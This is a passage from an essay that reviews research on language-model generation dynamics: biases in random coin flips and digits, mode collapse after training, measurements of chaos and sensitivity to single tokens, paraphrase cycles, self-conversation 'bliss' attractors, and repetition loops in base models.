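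ada's flips depended on history because it tended to repeat itself. In many later models the dependence remains but goes the other way.

Bigelow and colleagues told several OpenAI models to simulate a coin with a stated probability of tails. For each of 13 probabilities, they collected 200 sequences of up to 50 tokens. text-davinci-003 produced tails about as often as it should have but avoided long runs. People also avoid long runs when they try to make up a random sequence, because long runs don't look random to them. When the stated probability was exactly 50%, the model mostly alternated between heads and tails.

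A simple formula partly reproduced this behavior. If $p$ is the stated chance of tails and $m$ is the share of tails among the last five flips, the chance that the next flip is tails is

$$\max\big(0, \min(1,\, 2p - m)\big)$$

With $p = 0.5$, the chance of another tails is 0.2 after four tails in the last five flips, and zero after five. The model ada would almost certainly have written another tails.

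text-davinci-002 was heavily biased whatever the stated chance. GPT-4 followed the stated chance closely, with even less variation than text-davinci-003. Two versions of ChatGPT did well when tails was supposed to be less likely than heads, but when tails was supposed to be more likely, most of their sequences ended up repeating tails. So ada was not the only model that locked in on its own flips.

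Avoiding repetition seems to be common in assistants. In a preliminary study, *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, Harrison (2024) found that ChatGPT-3.5 repeated numbers even less often than people do. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits while showing it all its earlier ones. Overall, the model chose the digits reasonably evenly, but it tended to avoid those it had just given.

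Bigelow and colleagues also tested prompts that contained a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. A version of GPT-3.5 continued as if the flips were random when the prompt included little of the pattern, but with more of it, the model switched abruptly to repeating the pattern and gave correct continuations a probability close to 1. Jan K's remark about latching onto a pattern describes this well, although ada had produced its own pattern and here the researchers supplied it.

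They took the sudden switch as a sign that the model picks one explanation of the data instead of averaging over several, but averaging can also produce a sudden switch. The predictor in the column-of-zeros example averages over two explanations, and the probability it assigns to the column still climbs from 5% to 93% within eight flips, because the odds double with each flip. To tell which the model does, one would have to compare its switch with the exact curve that averaging predicts.

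None of these 2026 studies tested a current base model on a growing run of its own identical flips, so the evidence that four or five repeats are enough still comes from ada.

### Base models and their trained versions

janus's comparison had another weakness, which janus mentioned in a footnote. davinci probably wasn't the model that OpenAI had turned into text-davinci-002. The likelier starting point was code-davinci-002. janus found that its random numbers were typically very similar to davinci's, which helps, but a cleaner test would compare a trained model with its own base model.

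Gu and colleagues did this with OLMo 3, whose base model and reasoning version are both public. They asked each model for a random digit, with no reasoning beforehand, and recorded the probabilities.

| Digit | Base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5.9% | less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 13.2% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 10.0% | 0.1% |
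| 7 | 11.7% | 15.5% |
| 8 | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 5.7% | 0.2% |

By entropy, the base model's choice is about as varied as a fair choice among 9.6 digits, and the reasoning model's is about as varied as one among 2.7. The models also have different favorites, as they did in janus's comparison. The base model slightly prefers 4, while the reasoning model strongly prefers 3. These results are the best evidence that janus's main observation still holds for recent models.

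The finding about temperature has held up too. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10 for models that had had further training. The numbers became more evenly spread at first but never passed a statistical test, and at extreme temperatures the models often failed to answer in the required form.

Letting a model reason before it answers didn't solve the problem either. The models described the required distribution correctly but failed to sample from it. They did much better when the researchers supplied the randomness. Given a random starting number and the code for a random number generator, the strongest models could work through the steps and get the right output. In the seminar's terms, the transition rule can process randomness already in the text, but new randomness has to come from the sampling procedure, which adds little when the model puts 69% probability on one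 digit.

The loss of variety extends beyond digits. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on Gwern Branwen's website, describes it as a side effect of training on human preferences and similar methods, and gives the example of models that refuse to write unrhymed poems. This may be because such training usually scores one answer at a time. If 3 and 8 are equally good answers to a request for a random digit, a model that always outputs 3 scores as well as one that varies.

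OLMo 3's reasoning version went through several kinds of training in turn, including imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning, so the table can't show which of them narrowed the choice. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes OLMo, has released versions from the intermediate stages. Asking each one for a random digit would show where the narrowing begins, a point on which janus and the follow-up differ.

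## Whether attractors and chaos were ever measured, and by whom

Jan K ranked three texts by their Lyapunov exponents without measuring any of them. Other researchers have since measured much of what he named, mostly without mentioning the seminar, and have documented loops and cycles in generated text quite well. Nobody seems to have found a reliable Lyapunov exponent for ordinary text generation. Farid (2026) reviewed about 200 papers in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* and still listed finding one as an open problem.

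### What an estimate has to fix

An estimate of chaos starts with a small change to the prompt, but replacing even one word can be a large change. Researchers can get around this by adding a tiny amount to the list of numbers that the network looks up for each token before processing it. The change can then be almost as small as they like, but the altered prompt no longer corresponds to anything a person could type.

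Using the same random numbers in both runs also makes the measured divergence depend partly on the order of the vocabulary, which has nothing to do with the model's behavior. The program assigns each token a stretch of the scale from 0 to 1, in some fixed order, and picks the token whose stretch contains the random number. Suppose one prompt gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each, and a slightly different prompt gives "ant" 1%, "cat" 50% and "dog" 49%. In alphabetical order, the runs pick different tokens for 2% of random numbers, those below 0.01 and those between 0.50 and 0.51. If "ant" comes last, they differ for only 1%.

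Temperature zero removes random sampling but not rounding errors. A computer may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles several requests together, and this can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, so an experiment needs a control in which the prompt doesn't change.

Finally, because embedding distances level off, one has to choose the stopping point before seeing the curve.

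### A jump instead of a steady rate

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, came closest to the experiment that Jan K's definition requires. They ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at temperature zero and added tiny random amounts to the numbers representing the prompt. They compared the runs at each token using the network's hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction), and compared the finished texts using sentence embeddings.

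In about 90% of pairs, both runs chose the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, each run fed its own token back into the model, and the distance jumped and soon leveled off.

An exponential curve fits this pattern badly, as Jaca and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose the distance stays at 0.0001 for 80 tokens, then jumps to 0.4 at token 81 and stays there. Stopping at token 80 gives an exponent of 0, and stopping at token 81 gives $\ln(4000)/81$, or about 0.10 per token. Stopping at token 161 gives about half of that. The exponent mostly reflects how long the runs stayed together and when the researcher stopped measuring.

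They therefore also recorded the waiting time directly, as the number of tokens before the first difference. A good way to test Jan K's ranking would be to apply perturbations of the same size to the news opening, the Shakespeare poem and the seeded story, and compare the median waiting times. Jaca and colleagues didn't compare kinds of text in this way, so the ranking remains untested.

Another of their experiments bears on the dispute over the word "state". They limited how many tokens back the model could look. When it could look only at the current token, the perturbation couldn't spread and the runs never separated. With very short windows, the runs separated almost at once. With medium windows, they stayed together permanently, because once the altered prompt had dropped out of the window, only identical new text was left in it. With long windows, the runs separated again, after a delay.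 This is what one would expect if the state is everything in the window, as Jan K's critics argued.

The measured divergence was abrupt in the hidden states but more gradual in the sentence embeddings, which average over many tokens. A smooth curve computed from sentence embeddings could therefore come from the averaging rather than the model.

Jaca and colleagues concluded that language models show hallmark signatures of chaos. Their evidence for sensitivity is good, though it comes from one small model that is not a base model. Their evidence for exponential growth is weak, and they conceded that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust estimate of the exponent. Their perturbations were already about the size of the rounding step for typical values in the model's 16-bit arithmetic, so much smaller ones would have been rounded away.

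An earlier paper, *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), had argued that the classical exponent needs adjusting for language models and proposed "quasi-Lyapunov" exponents. According to Jaca and colleagues, these measure how a disturbance grows from layer to layer inside the network. Jan K's exponent describes growth from token to token, and a disturbance could grow through the layers without changing which token the model outputs.

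### Chaos without tokens

If discrete tokens are the obstacle, one can remove them. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, replaced the sampled token with a blend of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

$$F(x) = \sum_t p_t(x)\, e_t$$

Here $x$ is the current blend, $p_t(x)$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ after reading $x$, and $e_t$ is the list of numbers representing that token. If "is" gets 60% and "it" gets 40%, the next input is a point between the two words. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one blend, and each new blend replaces the old one. The state is therefore always a list of 896 numbers, so one can change it slightly and calculate a Lyapunov exponent in the usual way.

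Jones varied the temperature of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small assistant model, and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added inside the network to push it toward philosophical topics. Of about 262,000 combinations, 30% gave chaotic behavior, meaning an exponent above 0.001 and no repeating cycle of up to 32 steps. In a random sample of the chaotic cases, 74% were still chaotic after 100,000 steps. Most of the other combinations settled into repeating text. Scans of other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, also found both kinds of behavior.

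The mathematics shows where the sensitivity comes from. The derivative of $F$, which determines how much a small change grows in one step, is the product of two factors. One describes the network, and the other describes the competition between tokens. With only two tokens, of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the second factor is proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

At a given temperature, a small change in the logits shifts the probabilities of two competing tokens about 25 times as much when the tokens are tied as when one has 99%. This fits the jumps that Jaca and colleagues saw, since at temperature zero a tiny change can alter the text only where the top two tokens are almost tied.

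Jones also proved that some of the attractors exist, using interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks the largest possible rounding error. At one combination of settings, a two-step and a three-step cycle are both attracting, so the starting point determines which cycle the model settles into. This is a small example of the attractor landscape that Jan K had imagined. In a footnote, he had left open how changes inside the network would affect the landscape. Jones's results bear on that question, because steering is such a change and it moved the model between cycles and chaos.

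Rounding affected the chaotic loops much more than the periodic ones. Jones reran 192 of each in the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped the requests, which alters the rounding. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones.

These exponents are real, but Jones stated that the system studied is not ordinary sampled generation, in which the text grows. Farid's review appears to contain a contradiction on this point, since its summary table lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and Jones. I think both statements are right, because researchers have watched nearby texts separate but haven't found a steady rate at which ordinary generated texts do so.

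### One token that changes the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, studied small changes by comparing whole distributions of outcomes, which doesn't require sharing random numbers between runs. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer at temperature zero. At each token of that answer, they listed up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, continued the text 30 times from each, and had another model extract the final answers.

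In one case, the model was answering a question about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", and nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. In a math problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

The team tested 30 examples from each of seven tasks and used a statistical model to look for sudden changes in the distribution of answers. It found at least one such change in 63% of the examples for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% for a set of exam questions, 7% for short stories, and none for a task about tracking a coin. The stories had to end in one of two given ways, so the experiment couldn't detect other changes in the plot.

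Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a text reaches its end without sampling an alternative that would substantially shift the distribution. The averages ranged from 13% to 33%, depending on the task. Small risks at each token can produce such figures. If the risk is 1% per token, a text of 150 tokens has a $0.99^{150}$, or 22%, chance of reaching its end without such a shift. The formula printed in the paper must contain a mistake, because it subtracts the product of the risks from one, which would give nearly 100% in this example. The falling curves in the paper fit the standard formula used here.

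Jan K had listed the branching texts in Loom as examples of chaotic sequences. This experiment is good evidence that a single token can matter as much as he thought, at least for answers to questions. But it doesn't measure how quickly the texts separate, and the continuations after most tokens led to much the same answers. Sensitivity to the choice of token was concentrated at a few points, whereas "chaotic" would suggest that it is spread along the whole text.

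### Paraphrases that alternate

The clearest measurement of a cycle in ordinary text comes from repeated paraphrasing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. They used 1,000 English sentences with eight models and 400 Chinese sentences with four.

The wording began to alternate rather than drift further and further from the original. In one sentence about the American Senate, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in the seventh round, "acts as a protection" in the eighth, and "serves as a safeguard" again in the ninth.

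To put a number on this, the researchers calculated the edit distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier. It counts the letters one has to change to turn one text into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their score is

$$\tau = 1 - \text{average distance between } T_i \text{ and } T_{i-2}$$

where $T_i$ is the text after round $i$. The score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had simply stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle. The additional evidence is that paraphrases from even rounds resembled each other more than they resembled those from odd rounds.

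The cycle was hard to break. It persisted when the researchers switched randomly between four prompts, and when they switched between four models. Higher temperatures weakened it, but the text became nonsense before the cycle disappeared. When the researchers changed 5% of each text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. When they asked for a paraphrase that differed from both of the last two versions, the models went into a three-step cycle.

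Wang and colleagues attributed this to paraphrasing being reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that prefers certain wordings will tend to return to them. They found similar scores for other reversible tasks, including 0.87 for translating a text back and forth. Translation is weaker evidence than the rest because the text has to alternate between languages.

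In this experiment, each paraphrase replaces the previous text, so the whole text can be the state and can return to an earlier one, which Jan K's growing trajectories can't do. The result fits the standard definition of an attracting cycle better than anything in the seminar's post, but it describes assistants following an instruction, not a base model continuing a text. The researchers also didn't check whether a disturbed text returned to its old cycle or moved to a new one nearby. Applying Jan K's definition of an attractor sequence would require comparing the cycles reached from slightly different versions of a sentence.

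### Conversations that end in bliss

Anthropic described the best-known attractor in a language model in the safety report that accompanied Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its researchers had let two copies of a model talk to each other without a task. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in Asterisk, the researcher who set up the conversations recalled that basically all of them followed the same course. The models soon began discussing consciousness, then thanked each other at length, and arrived at something like spiritual bliss.

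In a passage that Nautilus reprinted, Anthropic called the models' bliss a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" that nobody had deliberately trained. According to the same passage, when the models could end a conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the bliss set in. The state therefore depended partly on an experimenter keeping the conversation going.

Many runs from the same opening ended alike, but an attractor should also draw in conversations that begin differently. The evidence for this is a figure reproduced in *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, from tests in which the models had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of those interactions reached the state within 50 turns. That is surprisingly high for conversations that had nothing to do with spirituality at the start, but most of them stayed outside the attractor or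 hadn't reached it yet.

Later models from the same company ended up on other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes more recent tests, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). Opus 4.6 most often talked about whether it was only performing (46%), and Haiku 4.5 about the conversation itself (50%). The 35% for Opus 4 may be compatible with "basically all", since a conversation can pass through a discussion of consciousness and still have a different main topic.

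*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found the pattern in other models besides Claude. A judge model sorted dialogues into six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. Models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all reached those two phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. The researchers also converted every message into an embedding and found that each model's dialogues shared a starting region and an ending region. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, so it would be worth repeating the classification with human readers.

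A model's behavior also depends on its conversation partner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a debate between Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Haiku about banning cell phones. Claude kept shifting from the ban to the question of whether they were really debating or just agreeing, and after several turns Gemini did the same. Across the experiments, one model often influenced its partner more than the partner influenced it.

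These studies come close to what Jan K meant by an attractor, and they include more conversations than he or janus had examined, but they don't show what happens after a disturbance. To test that, one could interrupt blissful conversations with a question about train timetables and count how often they become blissful again, much as janus had done by hand with the answer about bugs. Both that answer and the blissful conversations came from assistants, not base models.

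### How hard it is to leave a loop

Farid tested base models on what Jan K had called an absorbing sequence, and the measurements settle part of the argument about Proposition 1.

GPT-2 and a similar-sized model, Pythia-160M, each continued 40 prompts for 320 tokens at temperature zero. In both models, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, typically a phrase or sentence of about 22 tokens. For each repetition, Farid found the step where the loop was weakest and recorded the gap $\Delta$ between the score of the looping token and that of its closest competitor. If these were the only two tokens, the chance of leaving the loop at that step would be

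$$\frac{e^{-\Delta/T}}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

The table applies this formula to the median gaps in GPT-2. The real chances are somewhat higher, because there are other tokens and steps.

| Repetition | Median gap | Chance of leaving at $T = 1$ | Chance of leaving at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 41% | 33% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 2.6% | 0.07% |

So the loops got harder to leave as they went on. Only loops of 16 tokens or fewer can repeat 20 times in 320 tokens, so the last row describes a different group of loops from the first two.

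Farid also proved a version of the commenters' result about endless loops that includes temperature. If the gap grows like $\gamma \ln n$, where $n$ counts the repetitions, the chance of leaving the loop is roughly proportional to $n^{-\gamma/T}$. At $T = \gamma$ this is $1/n$ and the loop is certain to end, but at any lower temperature it may never end. The commenter's example of $1/n^{1.001}$ corresponds to a temperature just below $\gamma$.

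In the real models, the gaps seemed to stop growing. A curve that levels off fitted best for 21 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in Pythia. The runs were short, but the result agrees with the theorem that a transformer's scores stay within a fixed range. These loops would therefore end eventually. But GPT-2's gaps leveled off at a median of 4.2, and at a temperature of 0.3, a single competing token with that gap would be sampled only about once in 1.2 million tries.

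At ordinary temperatures, loops were much rarer. When Farid sampled 200-token texts from GPT-2, 68% ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3 and 27% at 0.5, but none did at 0.9 or above. This makes it more likely that Jan K's coin locked in so firmly because he had removed all but two tokens, though a prompt full of digits may also have contributed.

Farid may also have found some of Jan K's semantic loops by accident. Raising the temperature whenever a loop began cut exact loops from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. In a small test of a reasoning model at a temperature of 0.2, none of the 18 solutions repeated itself exactly, but the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words. Thirteen of the 18 reached the length limit.

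Nobody has mapped the basin of attraction, the set of prompts that lead to loops. Farid reported how a loop behaves once a model is in it, but listed which prompts lead there as a conjecture. The seminar had wanted the kind of explanation that could predict this from the prompt.

### What became of the program

The article Jan K announced on "evidential simulations" was also supposed to explain how circumstances can override the laws of text, but no article under that title seems to have appeared.

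The group's vocabulary spread further than its mathematics. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, an AAAI symposium paper, cited the seminar's first post, *Simulators* and "Simulacra are Things". They used "simulacra" for the contents of generated text, and distinguished simulacra that act like agents, such as a speaker urging people to recycle, from those that don't, such as a description of a forest. They didn't use the term "semiotic physics" or any of the group's formulas, and they ran no experiments.

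They also strengthened the central claim. Their "simulator hypothesis" holds that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the causal processes that produced the text. Critics had most reason to doubt this version of the theory, and Greenblatt's and Habryka's objections both apply to it.

Among the later experiments, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* has the clearest link to the group. Bigelow and colleagues cited janus's 2021 post about Loom when they compared text generation to a branching tree. They also cited "The Waluigi Effect", Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay arguing that training a chatbot to have a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. But they took their statistical methods from elsewhere, and the idea of branching text was older than the seminar.

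The other experiments appear to have developed independently. Wang and colleagues started from textbook dynamical systems theory and research on repetition. Jaca and colleagues placed their work in a line of research on chaos in neural networks dating to the 1980s. Farid credited Wang and Jones with the recent analysis of repetition loops as attractors, at least two years after Jan K wrote about absorbing sequences.
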